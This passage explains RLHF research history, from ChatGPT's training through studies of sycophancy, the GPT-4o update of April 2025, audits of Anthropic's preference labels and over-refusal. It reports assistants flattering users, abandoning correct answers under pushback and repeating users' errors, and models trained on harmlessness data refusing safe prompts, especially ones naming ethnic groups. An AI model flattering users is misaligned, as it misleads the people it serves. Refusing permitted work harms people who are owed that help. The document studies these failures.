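On 30 November 2022, the month after Gao and colleagues published their scaling laws, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, to the public. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025) calls it the fastest-growing technology product in history. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

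### What OpenAI disclosed about the training

In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods but with dialogue data. OpenAI started from a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training in early 2022. For supervised fine-tuning, people OpenAI called AI trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could see replies suggested by a model as they wrote. OpenAI combined these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue.

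To collect comparisons, OpenAI randomly selected messages the chatbot had written in conversations with trainers. The model wrote several alternatives to each message, and trainers ranked them. The conversations had already taken place, so the rankings could not affect how they continued, unlike workers' choices in Anthropic's red-teaming. OpenAI fitted reward models to the rankings, trained the policy with PPO, and repeated the process several times.

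One of the faults OpenAI listed was that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, which it said were hard to fix for three reasons. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model the wrong behavior, because the ideal answer depends on the information the model has, but the examples reflected what the trainer knew. If a trainer correctly names the architect of an obscure building that the model has no information about, the model learns to name an architect even when it lacks the information.

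The chatbot could also claim not to know an answer and then give it when the user rephrased the question. It usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant instead of asking, and it sometimes followed harmful instructions.

ChatGPT was also long-winded and often repeated that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. OpenAI attributed this to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and to overoptimisation, citing work by Stiennon and Gao. Singhal and colleagues later measured the same preference for length in other data.

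OpenAI's announcement didn't give the number of trainers or rankings, the agreement rate, or the improvement from each stage of training. It also didn't compare ChatGPT with a version trained only by imitation. The release showed that a chatbot trained with RLHF could attract a very large audience. The release alone doesn't establish how much of that success came from RLHF, because OpenAI had also changed the underlying model, written new dialogue data, and made the chatbot available to anyone on a free web page.

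### Did RLHF research mainly speed up AI?

The cause of ChatGPT's success mattered to researchers who had worked on RLHF to make AI safer. If RLHF's main effect had been to turn language models into a popular product, it might have hastened the dangers these researchers hoped to prevent.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He had expected simple versions of the method to have problems, because people can't always judge the consequences of an AI system's actions, and because a capable system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. But in 2017 most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in these problems. He wanted to show that the basic method worked so that others would study where it failed.

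He also argued that more ambitious proposals need the same components. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and training still depends on learning from the judge's costly decisions.

Christiano doubted that RLHF had sped up AI much, for three main reasons: imitation worked nearly as well for commercial purposes, other developers would have adopted RLHF eventually, and holding back useful methods would only lead to faster and more abrupt progress later. He made a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

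One reader replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The reader estimated its effect at about $10 billion of additional investment in AI. Christiano answered that GPT-3.5 was a much stronger model than GPT-3 and that ChatGPT was easier for the public to use. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

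This disagreement was partly about definitions. The reader was counting all investment in AI, which they put at $200–500 billion a year. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised such a total by 2–5%. He estimated that the release had brought forward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by one to four weeks, while the reader estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Neither had data to calculate these figures from.

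Researchers still disagreed about whether imitation could have produced a product comparable to ChatGPT. Christiano pointed to the modest difference he saw between text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained without reinforcement learning, and text-davinci-003, which it had trained with PPO. InstructGPT's win rate over its supervised version suggests that reinforcement learning had a larger effect, but OpenAI had trained those two models on different prompts.

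Readers soon cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as new evidence, because it was hostile to some users in early 2023 and they believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Others, also guessing at how it was trained, replied that Microsoft had probably just done the supervised training badly, since text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not repeat themselves as Bing's chatbot did.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, returned to the dispute in a postscript. He argued that RLHF had made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the media to accept, and so had helped start a race towards AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. He expected later alignment methods, which aim to make AI do what people intend, to have the same effect. In his view, AI that capable is dangerous because of the power it gives its users, so making each system easier to control also makes it easier to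 sell, but doesn't remove the danger.

Nielsen's argument concerns alignment research as a whole, so it doesn't depend on Christiano's estimate of a few days, but it does assume that control matters less than power. Christiano's case for starting with a basic method and studying its failures is much stronger for someone who thinks the main danger is AI that nobody can control. The benefits Christiano claimed came mostly from the research that RLHF made possible, so they could be real even if imitation would have produced an equally popular chatbot.

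### Agreement before and after human feedback

Sycophancy means fitting an answer to what the user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy. In December 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported it in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, using test questions written by language models. Users in these tests stated a view, such as one on politics or philosophy, and then asked a multiple-choice question. Models trained with RLHF tended to choose the answer that matched the user's view.

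Large models were similarly sycophantic before any RLHF, so human feedback can't be the only cause. One possible explanation is that a model has to infer what a user believes before it can agree, and larger models are better at this. They may also learn from web text that people who talk to each other often share opinions.

The tests had an artificial format, and their multiple-choice questions on politics often had no correct answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in responses to ordinary requests. They tested five assistants trained with human feedback: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

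In one test, a user asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a solution to a maths problem. The assistants were more positive about the same text if the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative if the user claimed to dislike it.

In another test, the user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologised and changed its answer to India when challenged. OpenAI had presented the ability to admit mistakes as a strength of ChatGPT's dialogue format, but users can't tell from an apology whether an answer was wrong if the assistant apologises either way.

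Even when users said they were really not sure, suggesting a wrong answer reduced the assistants' accuracy by up to 27%. Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least. The assistants also repeated users' errors. If a user attributed a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath and asked for an analysis, an assistant would discuss it as Plath's, although it could name the real author when asked.

An assistant should sometimes defer to a user who may know better, so changing an answer is not always a fault. The results also can't establish whether human feedback caused the behavior, because all five assistants had been trained with it and the tests included no comparable models without it.

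### Which features people's choices reward

To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had published in 2022. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted this formula to the workers' choices:

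P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much that feature affects the choice, and σ is the same function as in InstructGPT's loss. The formula predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, and a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on these data predicted roughly 72%. The 23 features therefore captured most of what such a reward model could learn.

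No single feature changed a reply's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. A feature that raises it from 50% to 56% has an α of 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. If these two features had the same weight, a reply that truthfully corrected the user's mistake would be as likely to win as one that agreed with it, other things being equal.

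The researchers also measured sycophancy while optimising answers against Claude 2's reward model, which was trained on human feedback about helpfulness and AI feedback about harmlessness. Picking the best of up to 32 answers reduced how often answers changed to suit the user's opinion or repeated the user's errors. During reinforcement learning, however, repeated errors and biased feedback both became more common.

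Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. Reinforcement learning did not remove it, as it should have if the reward model had strongly penalised it. For Claude 2, human feedback seems to have preserved some kinds of sycophancy and increased others, but it did not create the behaviour.

### Agreeable wrong answers against corrections

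Sharma and colleagues then tested directly whether people and the reward model would favor false replies that agreed with the user. They collected 266 common misconceptions and had a user state each one and ask for a comment. A model wrote 4,096 agreeing replies for each misconception, and the researchers used a reward model to select the most convincing.

Claude 2's reward model scored replies that agreed with a user's misconception above bare corrections 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher still, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply above the explained correction 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also preferred the explained correction in most cases, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

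The crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions, so a preference for replies that agreed with their own views can't explain their mistakes. They had no internet access, and a well-written argument for a false claim convinced some of them. Anthropic's 2022 reward model had made a similar error with an invented answer about US elections. The test was deliberately severe because it used the most persuasive of 4,096 replies, and ordinary replies are rarely that persuasive.

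A final experiment measured how much sycophancy these errors would cause. The researchers told a model to agree with users, drew 4,096 replies for each misconception and used a reward model to select one. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected reply was sycophantic about 75% of the time with Claude 2's reward model. The figure was about 25% with an ideal reward model that always ranked truthful replies above sycophantic ones, so a truthful reply was available for about three quarters of these misconceptions.

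### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy became a public problem for OpenAI when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

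OpenAI had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it found that they can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can change which answer wins. Suppose the main reward puts an honest answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 1.5 points ahead. If the ratings are weighted 25% and the main reward 75%, the honest answer wins by 0.375 points. If each is weighted 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.25 points. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

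OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Both accounts give the company's own judgement. OpenAI did not report retraining the update without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem the ratings caused. OpenAI also said that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect.

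The checks before release failed for a related reason. If people reward flattery when they rate single answers, a trial that relies on their ratings and preferences will not expose it. The results of OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly" off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

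### Is agreement always a fault?

Counting all agreement as sycophancy would penalise a model for confirming that Paris is the capital of France. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim needed correction or qualification. They had a language model grade each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, taking into account whether the claim was true. Its verdicts matched those of human judges on about 92% of examples.

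They used this grader on three sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's from 2022, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a website where members of the public vote between two models' answers, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one.

| Comparisons | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference |
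|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

In Anthropic's data, the preference for agreement was strong when users made accurate factual claims (+14.5 points) and much weaker when they made invalid moral claims or misjudged other people's behaviour (+3.4). Much of the apparent preference for flattery in these data may therefore be a reasonable preference for replies that confirm true claims. In Chatbot Arena, however, the preference for agreement was stronger for the invalid moral and interpersonal claims (+23.4) than for the accurate factual ones (+14.2). In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred replies that disagreed with the invalid claims (−2.3).

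Bhattacharjee and colleagues concluded that the data weaken the simple explanation that people generally reward flattery. But they did not train a model on the comparisons, and a weak preference in the labels can become a strong tendency in the policy. When ties are excluded, Anthropic's workers chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, an even weaker preference for long answers was enough to make a policy's answers much longer. A reward model might also learn to score agreement highly because many of the claims in its training data are accurate, and then score agreement with false claims highly too.

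### Instructions to AI judges and profiles of users

Sycophancy can also enter through AI feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring guides for 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the guide for supportiveness rewarded replies to users that "validate their views". The guide for social harmony favoured replies that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was factually wrong.

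They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against these guides with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to each prompt and compares them with their average. They also trained it against guides that stressed the opposite qualities. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when trained against the first guides, 36.9% when trained against the opposite ones, and 37.9% when trained against a neutral guide.

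The difference was small, but it appeared for all 20 qualities and grew during training. However, the researchers had chosen these qualities because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 qualities picked at random, the effect went in both directions. The experiment shows how a well-meant instruction can go wrong, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

The largest effect came from adding a user profile to the prompt, which required no training. Many chatbots now place such a profile before each question. The researchers tested 14 models on about 3,300 messages written to invite agreement from fictional users. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the same user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, with the smallest increase in Claude Opus 4.6 (0.3 points) and the largest in GPT-4o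 mini (21.4 points). A profile of someone else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not explain the increase.

These profiles described fictional people in full, while a real chatbot's memory of a user may be sparse or wrong. The results therefore measure how sensitive the models are to a profile, not how often users receive sycophantic answers. They still raise a doubt about one of OpenAI's responses to the GPT-4o episode, which was to offer more personalisation. Choosing a chatbot's manner is different from giving it a biography, but users could also choose a manner that makes the chatbot less likely to correct them.

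Bhattacharjee and colleagues review related studies, including one by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### Remedies and their results

A simple remedy is to prompt the reward model to favour truthful answers. Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. This led Claude 2's reward model to consistently select less sycophantic replies, without requiring new labels. It still fell well short of the ideal judge, because prompting can't make a reward model penalise a falsehood it doesn't detect.

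Changing the instructions to AI judges had a smaller effect. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, guides that emphasised the opposite of supportiveness, empathy and the other selected qualities lowered inappropriate agreement by about one point compared with the neutral guide. A model trained to value the opposite of empathy may have other faults, which a developer would have to check for.

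The position of a user's profile mattered more. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the question, the profile added 3.9 points of inappropriate agreement instead of 7. The researchers suggested that developers could leave the profile out when a question calls for a factual correction, but they didn't test this.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its pre-release tests, let behaviour problems block a launch, and give more weight to expert testers' judgement. These measures can stop a sycophantic model from reaching the public, but they don't change the rewards that make models sycophantic.

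Bhattacharjee and colleagues proposed correcting the human data by recruiting more representative annotators and reweighting the comparisons so that responses agreeing with a mistaken user are not preferred too often. They did not train a model on the corrected data. Singhal and colleagues tried a similar correction for length, with mixed results.

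## How good the 2022 labels were, by later audits

Before correcting human comparisons, developers need to know how many are wrong. The agreement rates reported in 2022 are only indirect evidence of this, because two labellers can agree on a bad choice or disagree for good reasons. Researchers have since audited the comparisons that Anthropic published, but outsiders can't check InstructGPT's rankings in the same way because OpenAI did not publish them.

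### What an agreement rate implies

Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that each labeller finds it with probability p, and that labellers' errors are independent. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives a p of about 84%.

Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time. If a researcher is right with probability q and a worker with probability w, they agree with probability qw + (1 − q)(1 − w). So if the researchers were also right 84% of the time, the workers were right about 69% of the time. This estimate depends on the borrowed 84% figure. If the researchers were always right, the workers' accuracy would be 63%, and if both groups were equally accurate, it would be about 75%.

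Reward models predicted about 72% of the workers' choices in the helpfulness data, which is hard to reconcile with the 69% figure. If 31% of the labels were random errors, even a perfect reward model could match only 69% of them. The 63% may have come from an unusually hard sample, as Bai and colleagues suspected, or the workers' errors may have followed patterns that a model can learn.

Purely random errors don't change which answer a reward model scores higher, but they shrink the gap between the scores. If careful judges would prefer A with probability P and a fraction ε of the labels are reversed, the data show a preference of

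P′ = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P)

and the reward model learns a gap of ln(P′/(1 − P′)).

| True score gap | Learned gap, 16% of labels reversed | Learned gap, 31% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| Very large | 1.66 | 0.80 |

Large gaps in reward shrink the most, so a disastrous answer scores only a little below a mediocre one. Smaller gaps also strengthen the KL penalty relative to the reward, unless developers adjust the penalty's coefficient.

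Random errors also raise the number of comparisons needed. For two nearly equal answers, reversing a fraction ε of the labels at random multiplies the majority's lead by 1 − 2ε, and the number of labels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size. Developers would therefore need about 2.2 times as many labels if 16% were reversed, and about 6.9 times as many if 31% were. More data doesn't help if the errors follow a pattern, because the reward model learns the pattern.

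### Doubtful labels in Anthropic's dataset

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used ten reward models to look for doubtful labels in Anthropic's data. They trained all ten on the same comparisons in different orders, then compared the average scores of the two replies in each pair. In about 25% of the pairs, the reply the worker had rejected scored higher, even though the models had trained on the worker's label. In one of these pairs, a user asked how to study for a test efficiently, and the worker had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of study advice.

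A reward model that predicts about 72% of people's choices disagrees with the other 28%, whether those choices are mistakes, close calls or minority tastes, so the 25% is not an estimate of the error rate. To check the labels, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge a separate set of pairs, sorted by average gap into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels 95.6% of the time in the group with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% where the gap was near zero, and 16.4% in the group with the most negative gaps, where it agreed with the reward models instead of the workers about five times out of six. This is good evidence that many of the most doubtful labels were wrong, although GPT-4 and the reward models may have the same biases, such as favoring longer answers.

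The researchers also divided the training data into tenths by average gap and trained a separate reward model on each. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest gaps did worse than guessing on new comparisons, and models trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made the models trained on them much more accurate. This test is partly circular, because the researchers had selected those pairs for contradicting the general pattern in the data.

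Policies trained on corrected labels provide better evidence. When Wang and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty, the policy's divergence from its starting point rose steadily if the reward model had learned from reversed or softened labels, but became erratic late in training if it had learned from the original ones. GPT-4 also judged the new policies' replies clearly better on harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement on ordinary requests. Correcting labels can't explain all of this gain, because another of the methods improved replies to harmful prompts without changing any labels, only by training the reward model to separate scores more widely where the preference was strong.

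*RLTHF* (2025) describes a similar correction for policies trained with DPO. Reversing the 25% of Anthropic's labels that a reward model rejected raised the trained policy's win rate over the supervised model from 51.0% to 55.7%. For OpenAI's Reddit summaries, reversing 20% of the labels raised the win rate only from 59.4% to 60.2%. The larger gain in dialogue fits the lower agreement between Anthropic's researchers and workers. Some of the reversed labels may still have been right, since the gain requires only that the reversals corrected more errors than they introduced.

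Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They used Cleanlab, a program that looks for probable labelling errors, which flagged 39% of the samples in Anthropic's data and 48% in a dataset of Reddit votes, but only 3.6% in HelpSteer, where people had rated each answer on a fixed scale.

Part of this difference probably comes from how the researchers used the data. They treated reward modelling as predicting a score or class for a single reply. Their 321,600 samples from Anthropic's dataset are about twice the number of comparisons, which suggests that they counted each reply as a separate sample. But a worker who chose between two bad replies did not label the better one good, so a program that treats preferred replies as good can flag a correct comparison as an error.

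*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method for estimating how each training comparison affects a reward model's performance on a small, carefully chosen set. The researchers used it to find labels that seemed to reward length or sycophancy, then had annotators judge those pairs again without seeing the original choice. They concluded that such biases were "not uncommon" in Anthropic's data. Because they selected suspicious pairs, the result can't be used to estimate an error rate for the whole dataset.

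### What the harmlessness comparisons contained

A correct comparison can still be a poor lesson. Anthropic had asked its red-teaming workers to choose the more harmful of two replies, so the other reply became the preferred one in training, however bad it was. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 of these preferred replies, about a tenth of the total, and sorted them into three groups:

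- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request.
- 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to answer, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense.
- 43.7% were harmful, and had won only because the alternative was worse.

Only one researcher read each conversation, so the boundaries between the groups are uncertain. Their result still quantifies the shortage of thoughtful replies that Bai and colleagues had described in 2022.

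Workers also interpreted "harmful" in very different ways. Some asked about violent crimes, while others asked what the model would write with alphabet noodles. The dataset doesn't record how serious each case was, so training weights them equally.

To find out what a model would learn from the data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models that had received little safety training on three versions of the dataset: the helpfulness comparisons alone, the full dataset, and the full dataset minus prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then tested the models on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that only sound dangerous.

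| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Without identity terms | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Without identity terms | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
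| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Without identity terms | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Training on the harmlessness comparisons made the models refuse many more unsafe prompts, but also many safe ones. Refusal rates varied with the group mentioned: GPT-2, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness data, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpfulness data. The models seem to have learned to treat some identity terms as signs of a harmful request. Removing prompts with these terms reduced refusals of safe prompts in two of the three models, but it also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts.

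These experiments probably exaggerate what a model would learn from the comparisons in Anthropic's own system. Chehbouni and colleagues first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies and then applied DPO, so the models learned directly from the nonsense and harmful answers. Anthropic had used the comparisons to train a reward model, which only learns that one reply is better than the other. The tested models were also much smaller than Anthropic's. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear when a model fails to understand the question.

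The dataset widely influenced research outside Anthropic. Chehbouni and colleagues examined 100 prominent papers that cited Bai and colleagues' study and found that about half mentioned an alignment tax or a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Later papers tended to treat the trade-off as an inevitable cost of safety, although Bai and colleagues had presented it partly as a limitation of their data.

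### Disagreement without error

Labellers' accuracy was calculated on the assumption that every pair has a right answer. If one person wants a brief reply and another wants a detailed one, both can label the same pair correctly and still disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information, such as these preferences, that affects people's choices but that the reward model never receives.

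They proved that ordinary reward models combine such choices in the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose that 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If every pair is equally common in the data, the results are:

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
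| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, although most people prefer A to either alternative. B may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but A would have scored highest if labellers had compared only A and B, without C. Developers may not realise that they settled a dispute between groups by choosing which answers to compare.

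Anthropic's dataset can't show how often this happened. Early datasets like it lack stable identifiers for the people who made the choices, so researchers can't tell whether a surprising label was a slip or that person's consistent preference (*PRISM-X*, 2026). Newer datasets make it possible to distinguish the two. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk and colleagues collected ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, along with their demographic details and stated values. They asked for conversations on controversial and value-laden subjects, and concluded that it matters whose feedback developers use.

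In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers to US opinion polls with those of different groups of Americans. Models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal and well-educated people. This doesn't mean that the labellers had passed on their own politics, because few of the labellers in OpenAI's survey were American, and written instructions, supervised examples and the original training text also influence a model's answers.

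Differences between datasets can be just as large. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues developed a way to find out what people reward without choosing the features in advance. They converted both replies in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network describes each difference using only a few of 32 learned features. A language model then put the features into words, and the researchers estimated how much each one changed a reply's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

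Public voters on Chatbot Arena disliked refusals, which lowered a reply's win rate by 31 percentage points. Anthropic's workers preferred refusals when a request was violent or illegal, and complying with such a request lowered the win rate by 14 points. Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, while Anthropic's workers and PRISM's participants disliked them. A developer who combines these datasets may therefore train one reward model on contradictory labels, even if each group's labels were consistent.

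### When raters contradict themselves

Some labels may be neither errors nor settled preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

Researchers looked for people who had rated nearly identical material more than once. In 20% of such cases in the PRISM dataset, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The researchers examined 44 inconsistent cases with identical text and judged that in 25 of them, the reply contained nothing to have a stable preference about. In 14 others, the person could reasonably have judged the reply in two ways, such as seeing a neutral answer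 about Kanye West as either balanced or evasive.

In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, people rated some requests twice, worded differently each time. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. They argue that inconsistency is therefore not just random noise that averages out. But the scale may explain part of this pattern. A person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent raters would tend to leave the stricter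 ones.

Developers could use a statistical model to account for unreliable raters and difficult items. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that developers lose nothing by discarding answers from a person with no preference, but need to ask a better question when a person's preference depends on the wording. They did not test whether filtering raters improves a reward model. Their evidence also comes from ratings on a scale, and people may find it easier to be consistent when choosing between two replies. Anthropic's 2022 data can't show whether they do, because workers seldom judged the same pair twice.

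### What raters miss

Labellers who are consistent and agree with each other can still overlook the same fault. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had people rate the overall quality of models' answers and mark specific errors in them. The overall ratings reflected many kinds of error but underweighted factual ones.

The researchers then asked models to write more or less assertively, and compared the factual errors that crowdworkers found with those found by more careful checking. The workers missed more errors when the answer sounded confident. Tone therefore affects how well people find mistakes as well as which answer they prefer, so asking them to look for mistakes is not enough. The researchers also found early signs that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

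Movva and colleagues estimated that, in Anthropic's labels, expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly made a reply 14 percentage points less likely to be preferred. Many of the labellers' choices may have been right, since evasive answers are often useless. But a reward model trained on them can learn to penalise uncertainty even when the alternative is a made-up answer, as in the US elections example from Anthropic's 2022 study.

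This kind of error does not lower the agreement rate. If a confident tone misleads both labellers, they still agree, and their shared mistake raises the estimate of their accuracy, p.

### Training raters and the conditions they work in

Developers can also try to change how people make comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple driving game. The vehicle loses a point for each move but gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. People watched two short stretches of play and chose the better one.

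A person can sensibly choose between clips by adding up the points earned in each, or by judging how close each decision was to the best one available. A vehicle that collects a coin while driving away from the goal can win by the first standard and lose by the second. If people use one standard and the learning algorithm is designed for the other, it learns the wrong reward even when people make no mistakes.

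The researchers tried three remedies. Showing people the relevant totals brought their choices close to the intended standard, but developers can't do this because it requires already knowing the reward. Teaching people the standard beforehand also worked well. Changing only the question helped in some settings but not in others. In a follow-up, the researchers trained people to follow a standard and then asked them to apply it in a new setting. People's choices in the new setting did not follow one of the standards at all, possibly because the longer task had tired them.

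The experiment did not involve chatbots, and the two standards largely coincide when people judge a single reply, so it is more relevant to conversations judged over several turns. It also shows a limit of agreement as a measure of quality, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could make people choose more uniformly without changing what those people wanted from the game.

Some labelling work leaves little time for careful judgement. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported on workers in Kenya who had labelled descriptions of violence and abuse for OpenAI through the contractor Sama, for take-home pay of about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. At 250 passages, a worker would have about two minutes for each, whereas WebGPT's contractors spent about ten minutes on each comparison. The Sama labels trained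 a filter for toxic text, not InstructGPT's reward model, and *Time* did not measure their accuracy.

### Testing reward models directly

In 2022, developers mostly judged a reward model by how well it predicted comparisons held back from training. Errors in those labels make the result hard to interpret. If a reward model is right with probability a and a fraction ε of the test labels are randomly wrong,

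measured accuracy = ε + (1 − 2ε)a

If 16% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 84%, a model that is right 90% of the time scores about 77%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores about 70%. A model can also raise its score by learning the labellers' habits. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary reward models kept improving on the original test labels for about 4,500 training steps, while their accuracy on GPT-4's labels fluctuated.

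RewardBench, released in 2024, replaced these comparisons with pairs chosen to have a clear right answer, in areas such as chat, safety and reasoning. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it rates the right answer higher. RewardBench 2, released in 2025, uses new prompts and usually sets one good answer against three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

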